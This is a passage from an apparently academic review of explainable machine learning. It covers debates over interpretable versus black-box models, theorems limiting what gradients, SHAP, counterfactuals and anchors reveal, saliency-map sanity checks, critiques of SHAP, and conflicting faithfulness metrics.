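The writers in this dispute disagree less about what to do than their language suggests. Rudin would ban black boxes only where an interpretable model performs equally well. Under her milder proposal, anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both proposals would allow a black box that is clearly more accurate.

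Babic and colleagues would accept a neural network that detects more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat if it is more accurate than an interpretable model. Rudin's proposed ban would allow it on the same condition. Babic and colleagues also imagine a system that predicts kidney damage to decide who gets scarce dialysis machines. For this they are stricter than Rudin's ban and want an interpretable model from the outset, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because they think patients are owed a fair procedure. According to Nicholson Price's 2025 review of their work in the online law journal Jotwell, Babic and Cohen later took a similar position, with interpretable models where procedural justice or democratic freedom is at stake and black boxes perhaps in much of medicine.

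Hatherley and colleagues would give doctors explanations together with information about how reliable the system is, what data it learned from and where it is known to fail. They disagree with Babic and colleagues about whether the explanation adds anything to that information.

Reasoning alone cannot settle this. It can show that a surrogate for the whole model is wrong somewhere, but few people would replace a good model because its surrogate gave false reasons for one refusal in ten thousand. It can also show that a false explanation may be useful, but that is not very reassuring if LIME names the wrong features a third of the time. Measuring the error rate requires tests on models whose workings are known, and finding out whether doctors notice the errors requires experiments with doctors. How much people would lose by adopting Rudin's remedy is also an empirical question. She writes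 that she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. If her experience is typical, people could often avoid the problem of false explanations by using a model they can read.

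## Mathematical limits on what an explanation can reveal

Even a correct explanation of a decision about one person, such as an exact gradient or a counterfactual that reverses the decision, may reveal almost nothing about how the model treats anyone else. Since 2022, several groups have proved theorems about when this happens.

### Informative and uninformative explanations

Günther, Szabados and colleagues, in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a person can rule out after reading an explanation. The person begins with some background knowledge, for instance that the model is a decision tree or that its output changes smoothly. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all functions that fit this knowledge. Learning the prediction for an applicant $x_0$ reduces the set, and learning the explanation $\mathcal{E}$ may reduce it further:

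$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

Here $f$ is the real model and $g$ is any function it might have been. For methods that allow several correct explanations, such as counterfactuals, the second set contains every function for which the given explanation would also be correct.

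Nearly every explanation excludes something, so an explanation should not count as informative just because the second set is smaller than the first. For example, a decision tree's gradient is zero except at its splits. Learning that the gradient is zero for someone earning £30,000 excludes every tree that splits at exactly £30,000. Trees that split a fraction of a penny away are still possible, and they treat practically everyone else the same as the excluded trees do.

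Günther and colleagues therefore compare the two sets by their predictions. Draw a random sample $S$ of other people, and list every combination of outputs that the functions in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if it has some chance of making the list shorter:

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

The notation $|_S$ means that we consider only the outputs on the sample. If the explanation is uninformative, for almost any sample of any size, every combination of outputs that was possible before the explanation is still possible.

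This test is lenient in one respect, since an explanation that settled the model's output for only one person in a million would pass. But a faithful explanation can still fail. "Your score is 0.2 because the model's output for you is 0.2" is faithful but adds nothing to the prediction. An earlier version of the paper compared how well the two sets of functions could fit random labels. Any explanation that passed that test also passes the current one, so calling an explanation uninformative is now a stronger claim.

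### A slope that fits two models

A small example shows how this works. A lender reduces each applicant to one number $x$ and approves anyone whose score is above zero. An applicant at $x=1$ has a score of 1, and a gradient explanation gives the slope there, which is also 1. Two of the models that fit these facts are

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=x-5(x-1)^2$$

At $x=2$ the first model gives a score of 2, an approval, while the second gives −3, a refusal. The slope of $g$ is 1 at $x=1$ but −9 at $x=2$. The explanation is exactly right about both models, but an applicant who relied on it to move from 1 to 2 would be making a mistake if the lender used $g$.

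Now add one more fact, that the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, never exceeds $\beta$ in size. Then every candidate model $h$ has to satisfy

$$h(1+t)\;\ge\; h(1)+h'(1)\,t-\tfrac{\beta}{2}t^2$$

where $t$ is the distance moved. If $\beta=1$, the score at $x=2$ is at least $1+1-0.5=1.5$, so the lender approves. The same inequality guarantees approval everywhere from about 0.27 to 3.73. It rules out $g$, whose second derivative is −10.

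This conclusion depends on knowing the slope. Someone who knew only the score and the limit on curvature could not rule out a straight line falling from 1 to −3. The limit also has to be tight enough. At $\beta=4$ the guaranteed score at $x=2$ is zero, and with any larger limit the applicant cannot be sure of approval there.

### The theorems for four kinds of explanation

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for gradients, SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below £35,000 and debts above £10,000", reported with its precision, which is the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

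| Explanation | Uninformative if the user knows only that the model is | Informative if the user also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a differentiable function, even one with a limited slope, or a polynomial | a limit on the slope and on how fast it changes, or limits on the polynomial's degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | a decision tree | a limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor | a decision tree, if the rule has exceptions | a limit on the tree's depth, or that the rule has no exceptions |
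| Counterfactual | a decision tree, a continuous function or a differentiable function | a limit on the tree's depth, or a limit on the slope together with the score at the counterfactual, or that no smaller change would reverse the decision |

For gradients, the proof starts with any function that fits the prediction and any finite list of other applicants. None of them is at exactly the same position as the person whose decision is being explained, so a small region around her contains no other applicants. Inside that region, one can bend the function until it has the required slope, without changing anyone else's score. Even an almost straight line can contain such a bend. For example, the function $x-0.001\sin(3000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, but its slope at zero is −2 instead of 1.

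An applicant's SHAP values may not reveal how the model scores other people, even though SHAP depends on much more of the model than a slope does. The theorem concerns the version of SHAP that fills in unknown features from other people's records. Calculating it requires only the model's average output and its outputs for hybrid records that share at least one value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, a randomly drawn person almost never has exactly the applicant's income, debts or any other value. A deep enough tree can therefore put that person in a tiny leaf with any score, without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

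The theorem also covers models that add up one function for each feature, if those functions are trees of unlimited depth. This is the most surprising case, because SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly for such models. An applicant may correctly learn that her income of £30,000 took 0.2 off her score, but she can't infer anything about an income of £30,500, because the income function may jump in between. However, SHAP is informative about functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid, as long as people are spread over the whole grid. A form with only tick-boxes would be closer to this case.

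The paper proves no separate theorem for LIME, which it treats as a variant of the gradient. LIME is also limited because it estimates its linear model from a finite number of randomly altered inputs. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats those inputs as a communication channel with limited capacity. If the explanation contains more information than the channel can carry, no procedure can recover it reliably, even when a simple and correct explanation exists. For example, picking out 5 relevant features from 100 means choosing among about 75 million possibilities, which takes 26 bits. If each altered input supplied a hundredth of a bit, LIME would need at least 2,600 of them. More computation reduces this problem, unlike the problem with gradients.

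The result for counterfactuals depends on whether the counterfactual is the nearest one. If an applicant on £30,000 learns only that the model would have approved her on £45,000, the model might still refuse her on £46,000. If she also knows that £45,000 is the lowest income above her own at which the model would approve her, she can conclude that it would refuse her at every income in between. She still wouldn't know whether it would approve her on £46,000. To find out, she would need the score at £45,000 and a limit on how fast scores change with income. If that score is 0.2 above the threshold and can't change by more than 0.02 for each £1,000, the model would approve her at any income from £45,000 to £55,000.

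Günther and colleagues write that practical implementations never guarantee the nearest counterfactual, because they rely on heuristic searches. This is fair for a large neural network, but it seems too sweeping for a single decision tree, where a program can find the closest point in every leaf that gives approval and pick the nearest of those points.

### Certainty and probability

The result for anchors shows one way the definition of an informative explanation is demanding. If a rule has 95% precision, the model refuses 95% of the people who satisfy it. Under the theorem, such a rule is uninformative about a tree of unlimited depth, because any particular finite group of people might all be among the exceptions.

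But if someone draws 20 people at random from those who satisfy the rule, the probability that the model approves all of them is $0.05^{20}$, or about $10^{-26}$. A user can therefore reasonably expect the model to refuse most of them. The definition does not count this expectation as something the explanation reveals, because it includes only what the user can exclude with certainty.

Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, though for anchors only if the rules do not overlap. A bank that averages SHAP values over 10,000 customers therefore can't be certain how its model treats the next customer. It may still have good statistical evidence, but the researchers leave extending their framework to conclusions that hold with high probability for future work.

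### Attributions that cannot answer a simple question

One can ask whether an explanation answers a particular question about a model, rather than whether it rules out anything at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) does this for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline average. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate term for each feature, the method can work out each feature's contribution from its own term. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slopes along a line from a baseline input to the case in question. The paper proves that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing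 at inferring how the model behaves.

Someone might ask whether a small raise would increase the score of an applicant who earns £40,000. Suppose the model uses only income and the baseline is two customers, who earn £20,000 and £60,000. The model gives the applicant 0.5 and the customers 0.4 and 0.2 respectively, so the contribution of income is 0.5 minus the customers' average of 0.3, or +0.2. This calculation uses the model's scores at only three incomes. The score could be rising at £40,000 and fall later, or it could already be falling, and the contribution would be +0.2 in both cases.

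Any rule for interpreting "+0.2" must treat the rising and falling curves the same way. If it calls the rising curve rising with probability $p$, it also calls the falling curve rising with probability $p$, so it is right about the falling curve with probability $1-p$. The two success rates add up to 1, so the rule's average accuracy across the two curves is 50%, the same as a coin flip.

The argument requires a model flexible enough to bend between the three points and a baseline that includes people outside the range the user is asking about. If every baseline customer earned within a few pounds of the applicant, the contribution would depend on the part of the curve she cares about. A plain gradient, which is not complete, does answer her question for a small enough raise, provided the slope isn't zero.

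SHAP is both complete and linear, so Sarpong and Commey are not quite right to summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata. However, SHAP does not answer the applicant's question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Anyone with access to the model could answer the applicant's question by entering £41,000.

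Simple models have this problem too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, while attributions to groups of features can succeed. A similar problem arises with a rule that approves only applicants who have both a job and a guarantor. When an approved applicant is compared with a person who has neither, SHAP gives half the credit to the job and half to the guarantor. Losing the guarantor would reduce the score to zero, though a reader might expect it to halve the score.

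### Useful advice that has to jump

The third result is about explanations used as advice. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that no attribution method can always provide recourse and be robust. An explanation provides recourse if it points in a direction that would get the applicant a sufficiently better result, whenever one is within reach. It is robust if a small change in the applicant's details produces only a small change in the explanation.

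Fokkema and colleagues take one example from van Erven's attempts to get a transport card for the Dutch railways, whose website kept rejecting his photograph. They imagine a contrast check that squares the difference in average brightness between the person and the background. When the two are equally bright, making the background either darker or lighter would help. They tried gradient methods, SHAP and two versions of LIME on such a photograph, and every method produced a flat map that gave the user no useful direction.

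The proof uses the same kind of U-shaped function. Suppose the score is $x^2$ and each user wants to raise it by at least 1 by moving at most 2. Moving up works for anyone at −0.75 or above, and moving down works for anyone at 0.75 or below. Someone at 3 therefore needs a positive number as advice, and someone at −3 needs a negative one. If the advice changes continuously between them, it must equal zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75. A person at that point gets no advice, although moving in either direction would work.

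The general theorem needs only mild assumptions. The user's satisfaction must depend on the model's outputs before and after the change, and some improvement must exist that would satisfy a user who is not yet satisfied. The possible inputs must include a line segment longer than the greatest distance the user can move. Under these conditions, there is always some continuous model for which no method can provide both recourse and robustness. The theorem also covers counterfactuals, which always provide recourse when it exists and so are not robust for such a model.

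This result weakens one criticism of explanations. Opposite pieces of advice to two nearly identical applicants may both be correct, so an auditor can't conclude from the difference alone that the software is unreliable. Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize recourse when the two properties conflict. They also suggest listing all the directions that work instead of choosing one, which would have solved the problem with the photograph. Restricting the model can also avoid the conflict. If the inputs it approves form a convex region, one without dents or holes, then the nearest counterfactual changes continuously and always provides recourse. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few complicated models do.

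Explanations can also be unstable when a bank retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be all of faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry almost the same information. If salary and monthly bank deposits are nearly interchangeable, one accurate model may rely more on salary and another on deposits. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, and a ranking that stays the same by leaving the two features tied is incomplete. The paper gives a four-line proof, along with a computer check of it in the proof language Lean.

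### True but uninformative

The theorems of Günther and colleagues support a criticism that is harder to answer than the charge that explanations are false. A bank could respond to Rudin by improving its software until every slope and SHAP value was exact. The theorems would still apply, because they already assume that the software is exact and the bank is honest. The user lacks knowledge of the model that a better calculation of the same explanation can't supply.

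People tend to fill that gap with assumptions. Günther and colleagues give the example of a doctor who reads SHAP values as a guide to how the model's output would change if the patient's highlighted measurement changed. The SHAP values alone don't support that conclusion, so it may be false even though the explanation is true.

They accept explanations as heuristics for exploring data or debugging, where an occasional wrong inference does little harm, and object mainly to relying on them in high-risk decisions. Being informative is only a minimum requirement, so an informative explanation may still be a bad one.

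### What the theorems leave open about a trained model

The theorems prove that some functions consistent with an explanation behave badly, but they don't establish whether the bank's model is one of them. A network trained on repayment records may never bend as sharply as $g$ did in the example above. Günther and colleagues do show a picture of a random forest whose decision changes back almost as soon as one moves away from the counterfactual, so the problem is not limited to functions constructed for a proof. But one example doesn't show how often this happens, which would have to be measured on real models.

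The positive theorems are similarly hard to apply. A sum of 300 trees, each six splits deep, is equivalent to a single tree with a depth of at most 1,800, so a user who knows these numbers technically meets the condition for SHAP to be informative. However, the proof relies on a sample with more people than the tree has leaves, and a tree of that depth could have about $10^{542}$ leaves. The explanation would therefore meet the definition of informative but be useless in practice. Günther and colleagues leave open how much information an explanation contains, which matters more in practice than whether it contains any.

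The definition also implies that every explanation is uninformative to the bank's own engineers. They have the complete model, so the set $\mathcal{F}$ contains just one function and no explanation can make it smaller. Yet LIME helped researchers discover that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting", which they could in principle have worked out from the classifier itself. People can't see all the consequences of a formula they have, and the definition doesn't measure the value of pointing one out. The theorems are therefore more damaging to explanations for loan applicants, who know almost nothing about the model, than to explanations for developers.

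### What a developer could disclose

Since the negative results depend on what the user knows, a developer can sometimes avoid them by disclosing more about the model. For a gradient, Günther and colleagues suggest reporting a radius around the applicant and a limit on how fast the slope changes within it. In the worked example, a radius of 1 and a limit of 1 would guarantee a score of at least 1.5 at $x=2$. Such a limit is easier to provide than one for the whole model because it only has to hold within the radius.

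According to *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), computing the exact maximum rate of change of a large neural network is intractable, while additive models and ensembles of trees allow direct formulas. For deep networks, the paper proposes averaging the explanation over random variations of the input, which guarantees that the averaged explanation changes slowly as the input changes. When the explanation is a gradient, this average describes how the model generally behaves around an applicant, and it may not hold for a particular person nearby.

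*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that uses only the model's outputs to look for the largest box around an applicant in which the explanation keeps a chosen level of fidelity. The method samples points in a box and compares the explanation's predictions with the model's. If every sampled point meets the chosen level, it tries a larger box; otherwise, it tries a smaller one. The most elaborate version concentrates its queries near the points where fidelity was lowest.

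The result is a probabilistic guarantee. If the explanation fails in 1% of a box, the probability that 1,000 random queries all miss the failures is about 0.00004. If it fails in only a millionth of the box, the queries will almost certainly miss them. Günther and colleagues construct functions whose bad behaviour is confined to regions this small, so such a certificate doesn't refute their theorems. It would still be useful to most applicants, who have little reason to worry about a one-in-a-million exception.

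Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Studies that followed it would state the baseline and how the method treats missing features. Readers would then know what SHAP had calculated, but they still couldn't infer how the model behaves elsewhere. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes a template for disclosing how unstable a ranking is.

A developer could also build the model to meet the conditions, for example by limiting its curvature during training. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for everyone only if it is already simple. This kind of simplicity is different from the readability that Rudin recommends. A network with 100 inputs and gentle curvature has informative slopes but is still far too complicated to read. An applicant would have to take the bank's word for the limit on curvature, because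 outsiders find explanations hard to audit, though a regulator with access to the model could run the trust-region search itself.

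## Tests against models whose workings are known

Rudin argues that a simple explanation must misdescribe a complicated model somewhere, but her argument does not establish how often this happens. To measure that, researchers have to know what the model relies on, and for most black boxes nobody does. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, lists the lack of a known right answer as one of the difficulties. Researchers get around it by scrambling a trained model, building a model around a known rule, or using models small enough to check on every possible input.

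### Scrambling the model

If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on networks ranging from small ones for handwritten digits to Inception v3, a large photograph classifier. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back until no trained weights were left. In a separate experiment they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network on them. That network memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images.

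Plain gradients passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to mark whole regions of the image, also passed. Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using any model. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided BackProp maps, failed too.

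The results for two other methods were mixed. One was Integrated Gradients and the other multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. After the scrambling, a photographed bird was still visible in their maps, but the maps no longer agreed with the originals about which pixels counted for the label and which against. A model with two pixels shows how this can happen:

$$f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2,\qquad \text{gradient}\times\text{input}=(w_1x_1,\;w_2x_2)$$

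If the second pixel is black, $x_2=0$ and its contribution is zero whatever the weights are. A bright object on a black background will therefore appear in the map even when the weights are random, and someone judging the map by eye may conclude that the network has recognised the object.

Later results depend on the network, so a pass on one network is weak evidence about another. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) found that every method it compared passed the weight test on a simple network with synthetic images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), the amount of change differed between detectors, and a method could fail on only one of them.

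Passing the weight-randomization test is weak evidence that a method is faithful. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A program that converted the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, since new weights would produce a new pattern. Failure is more conclusive. Adebayo and colleagues argue that one can reject a method for any task that depends on something the method ignores. For example, a developer can't use a heatmap to find a network's mistakes if an untrained network would produce the same heatmap.

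### Planting a feature

A more demanding test is to make a model rely on a particular feature and check whether the explanation highlights it. Suppose researchers shuffle the diagnoses on a set of X-rays and then stamp a small white square on every image now labelled positive. Nothing else in the images predicts the label, so a network that correctly labels 99% of new stamped and unstamped images must be using the square. If the square covers 2% of the image, a random heatmap would put about 2% of its weight there, and a good one should put far more.

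This test works only if the square is the only useful clue. If the researchers kept the real diagnoses and stamped 90% of the positive images, the network could use the square, the disease or both, and a heatmap that highlighted a lung might be correct. They would have to remove the squares and see how much the predictions changed before they could judge the heatmap.

In the chest X-ray case that Oh and Jin describe, heatmaps passed an accidental version of this test by showing that the networks relied on image markers. We can't infer from this case how many faults heatmaps miss, because researchers who see nothing odd on a heatmap have no reason to look further.

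A planted square is also easier to find than most of the features a real model uses. It is in one place and has a large effect, while a lending model may combine dozens of weak, correlated features. A method may therefore find the square and still do badly on the lending model, though a method that misses the square is unlikely to do well there.

### SHAP and logical relevance

When a model has only a few features, researchers can list every possible input and work out by logic which features matter to a decision. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if fixing those features at the applicant's values $v$ guarantees the same output, whatever the other features are:

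$$\forall x:\;(x_S=v_S)\Rightarrow f(x)=f(v)$$

A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be dropped, and irrelevant otherwise. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compared this classification with exact SHAP values and concluded that SHAP's whole approach is "fundamentally flawed".

Their later article in *Communications of the ACM*, also titled *Explainability is Not a Game*, gives the example of a college's model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student does. It predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the others, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban homes, 4 for other arts students, and 0 for humanities and science students. An honours student from an urban home who studies sciences gets a prediction of 1 because she is an honours student, and changing her home or subject would not alter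 it. But her SHAP values are 0 for honours status, 0.08 for her home and −0.5 for her subject.

The zero comes from averaging over the orders in which one could learn the facts about her:

| Already known | Expected prediction | After learning she is an honours student | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.42 | 1 | −0.42 | 1/3 |
| Urban home | 1.67 | 1 | −0.67 | 1/6 |
| Sciences | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | 1/6 |
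| Urban home and sciences | 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes cancel exactly, so the SHAP value for honours status is zero. That is the correct average effect on expectations, which is what SHAP is defined to calculate. Honours status was the only thing that mattered to this prediction, so it would be a mistake to read the zero as meaning that it didn't matter. People do read SHAP values this way, so the example is a fair criticism of how they use the method.

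Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, on all 16 possible inputs to each. Their headline percentages count functions with at least one bad case among the 16. Dividing their counts of faults by the 1,048,544 cases gives a different impression:

| Fault | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets some credit | 99.67% | 75% |
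| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature gets no credit | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The most common fault is often harmless. Suppose a lender approves only people who have both a job and a guarantor, and refuses a woman who has a job but no guarantor. The missing guarantor is enough for refusal, so her job is logically irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally likely, SHAP still gives +0.125 to the job, along with −0.375 to the guarantor. Most people would accept this as a description of the decision, since the job counted in her favour but wasn't enough. Reversed rankings are more serious and occur in about one case in ten.

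### Errors in the SHAP software

Those figures concern exact SHAP values, but the software usually estimates them. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP tool's feature rankings with exact ones for decision trees trained on six small datasets. The tool got the whole ranking right in 113 of 3,200 cases, or 3.5%.

This standard is strict because a single reversed pair makes a ranking wrong, and a ranking of ten features contains 45 pairs. In 70% of cases the tool reversed no more than eight pairs. On one dataset with six features, it got 50 of 64 rankings fully correct and never reversed more than two pairs. On another, with ten features, it reversed more than four pairs every time. Ten yes-or-no features have only 1,024 subsets, so a developer with a model this small could avoid the problem by calculating the values exactly.

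Better estimates would not correct the fault in the honours student example. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, report examples of the same fault in continuous and differentiable models, so it isn't confined to tables of ones and zeros. They propose keeping the Shapley formula but giving a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient to determine the prediction and 0 if not, which gives all the credit in the example to the student's honours status.

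*Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no score that always respects relevance can be computed efficiently in general. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues test sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. This makes their tool fast, but a set of features that is sufficient on the sample may not be sufficient for other inputs.

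They also compared their tool's top five features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1, and concluded that there was essentially no correlation. That fits the handwritten digits, where the average overlap was 0.0, but not the iris flower data, where it was 0.84. High overlap is easier to get with as few features as the iris data has, though. The comparison shows that the two tools' scores differ, not that SHAP missed a known answer.

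### Heatmaps and doctors' markings

Medical researchers often test heatmaps by asking doctors to outline the diseased area on a scan. They then measure the overlap between the highlighted pixels $H$ and the doctor's outline $D$:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|H\cap D|}{|H\cup D|}$$

If each contains 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or about 0.33.

This measures agreement with doctors, not faithfulness to the model. If a network diagnoses infection from the marker in the corner of an X-ray, a perfectly faithful heatmap would highlight the marker and score zero. A method like Guided BackProp, which still traces an object's edges after the network's weights have been randomized, might score quite well if the diseased area had a clear edge. Dembinsky and colleagues point out more generally that someone looking at an odd heatmap can't tell whether the model or the explanation is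 at fault. A sensible-looking heatmap is no more reliable, because an unfaithful method may hide a flawed model.

Researchers could make the doctors' outlines more useful by editing the scans to cover the outlined area with healthy-looking tissue. If the network's disease score then drops sharply, the network was using that area, and a heatmap that left it out was wrong. If the score stays the same, a heatmap that left it out may be correct. The edit has to look natural, or the score might change because of the patch itself. Without this check, low overlap between the heatmap and the outline is a reason to investigate the network, but it doesn't measure the heatmap's error.

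### Changing features inside a trained model

Some recent work tests explanations of trained models by intervening on the models directly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this with 116 features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate components. The study changed the features and compared the effects with the importance SHAP assigned to them. The correlation was 0.26 with a linear classifier and 0.28 with a small neural network. Both results were statistically significant, so SHAP did better than chance. But if the quantities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 means that SHAP puts two randomly chosen features in the right order a little under 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

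SHAP did worse at identifying whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Its correlation with the measured direction was close to zero for the linear classifier and not significant for the neural network. The linear classifier's own weights did better than SHAP, with a correlation of 0.41.

The size of these correlations depended partly on where the experimenters changed the features. Changing them only at the last token, the last unit of text the model had read, gave better agreement than changing them throughout the text. A low correlation can therefore reflect a mismatch between what SHAP explained and what the experimenters changed.

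### Why faithfulness scores conflict

When researchers can't build a known correct explanation into a model, they usually score an explanation by removing or altering features and observing how the output changes. The many scores of this kind often disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compared eight of them and constructed a case where three conflict even though the model's workings are completely known.

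The model has four yes-or-no features and gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Three explanations each assign four contributions, and the scores are as follows:

| Contributions of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity: average squared error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Sufficiency: points lost when only the top two features remain (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness: points lost when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
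|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one of the three scores. The one that exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature comes last on the other two. This can happen because features work together. Removing feature 1 takes away 12 points, but features 1 and 2 on their own add only 1 point, so most of feature 1's effect must come from combining with features 3 and 4.

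More data or better software wouldn't resolve this conflict, because it doesn't come from measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but that a list of features doesn't specify which claim is being made. "Features 1 and 2" might mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. An evaluator has to decide which claim the user needs to be true, then choose the score that tests it.

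Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing the reasons to give a refused borrower, which picks the factors with the largest Shapley contributions. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the bank's record of her credit use was wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

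Ranking the factors by what correcting each one would achieve also has a flaw. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one achieves nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases.

Some scores are also too easy to pass. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers sometimes check whether the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. SHAP passes by construction, so the check cannot show whether it divided the total correctly. Another common score restores an image's pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the network's confidence recovers. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) objects that the network may regain its confidence through different internal features from those it used on the full image, so the paper tests whether the recovery still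 depends on the original features. It also tests a black input to detect evidence for a label that arises without any image content.

### From test models to deployed ones

SHAP's rate of reversed rankings at a bank could be higher or lower than 10%. Marques-Silva and Huang gave equal weight to each of the 65,534 functions of four features. Only 2,168 of these, or about 3%, are regular, meaning that each feature with any effect always pushes the output in the same direction. Lending models tend to be more regular, because a higher income rarely counts against an applicant. But they also have many more features, which are often correlated, and the SHAP tool made many mistakes even with ten independent ones.

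Results about image networks are also hard to transfer because the same method can pass a test on one network and fail it on another. A hospital therefore can't rely on a test that somebody else ran on a different network. A failure that follows from a method's formula transfers better. For example, a method that multiplies by the input will hide black pixels in any network.

A developer can reduce the uncertainty by testing the explanation method on models like its own. A bank could copy its lending data, add an invented feature that determines the outcome for some applicants, retrain the model and check whether LIME reports the feature for those applicants. If LIME succeeded in all 100 test cases, its true failure rate on such cases could still be about 3%, because a method with that failure rate would pass all 100 about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100}\approx0.05$). With 50,000 refusals a year,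 that rate could mean up to 1,500 wrong explanations.

### Failed tests before release

Bove and colleagues recommend checking an explanation's faithfulness before its other qualities. Developers can do this without involving users, and an unfaithful explanation may lead users to reject a good system or trust a bad one. Bove and colleagues treat gradient-based methods as faithful by design because a fixed formula defines them. The randomization results for Guided BackProp, which also follows a fixed formula, count against this view.

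If LIME fails the bank's test, the bank shouldn't send LIME's reasons to customers. The failure alone isn't a reason to withhold the lending model, unless the bank was relying on LIME to show that the model ignores something it must not use, such as postcode. In that case, the bank would need other evidence before release. It could start by changing the postcode in thousands of applications and checking whether the scores move, but it would also have to look for other features that reveal where an applicant lives.

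## Measurements of disagreement between explanations

A bank may find that LIME and SHAP both do reasonably well in tests but give different reasons for refusing the same applicant. It then has to decide which reasons to believe. Krishna and colleagues studied how often such conflicts happen and what data scientists do about them. Their paper first appeared in 2022, and the figures here come from the 2024 journal version.

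### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues spent half an hour interviewing each of 25 data scientists at three American technology and financial companies. All used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always explained a prediction with more than one method, and 21 said they had often seen the explanations disagree. The researchers recruited partly through the companies' explainable-AI groups, so data scientists in general may see such disagreement less often.

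The interviewees usually looked at the five to ten features with the largest contributions. They saw a disagreement if two explanations had different top features (21 people), showed a feature affecting the prediction in opposite directions (19), ranked the top features differently (18), or reversed the order of two features the interviewee cared about, such as salary and credit score (16). Almost nobody compared the contribution values, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities.

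The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the sets of $k$ features with the largest contributions in two explanations, ignoring plus and minus signs. Feature agreement is the share that the two sets have in common:

$$\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

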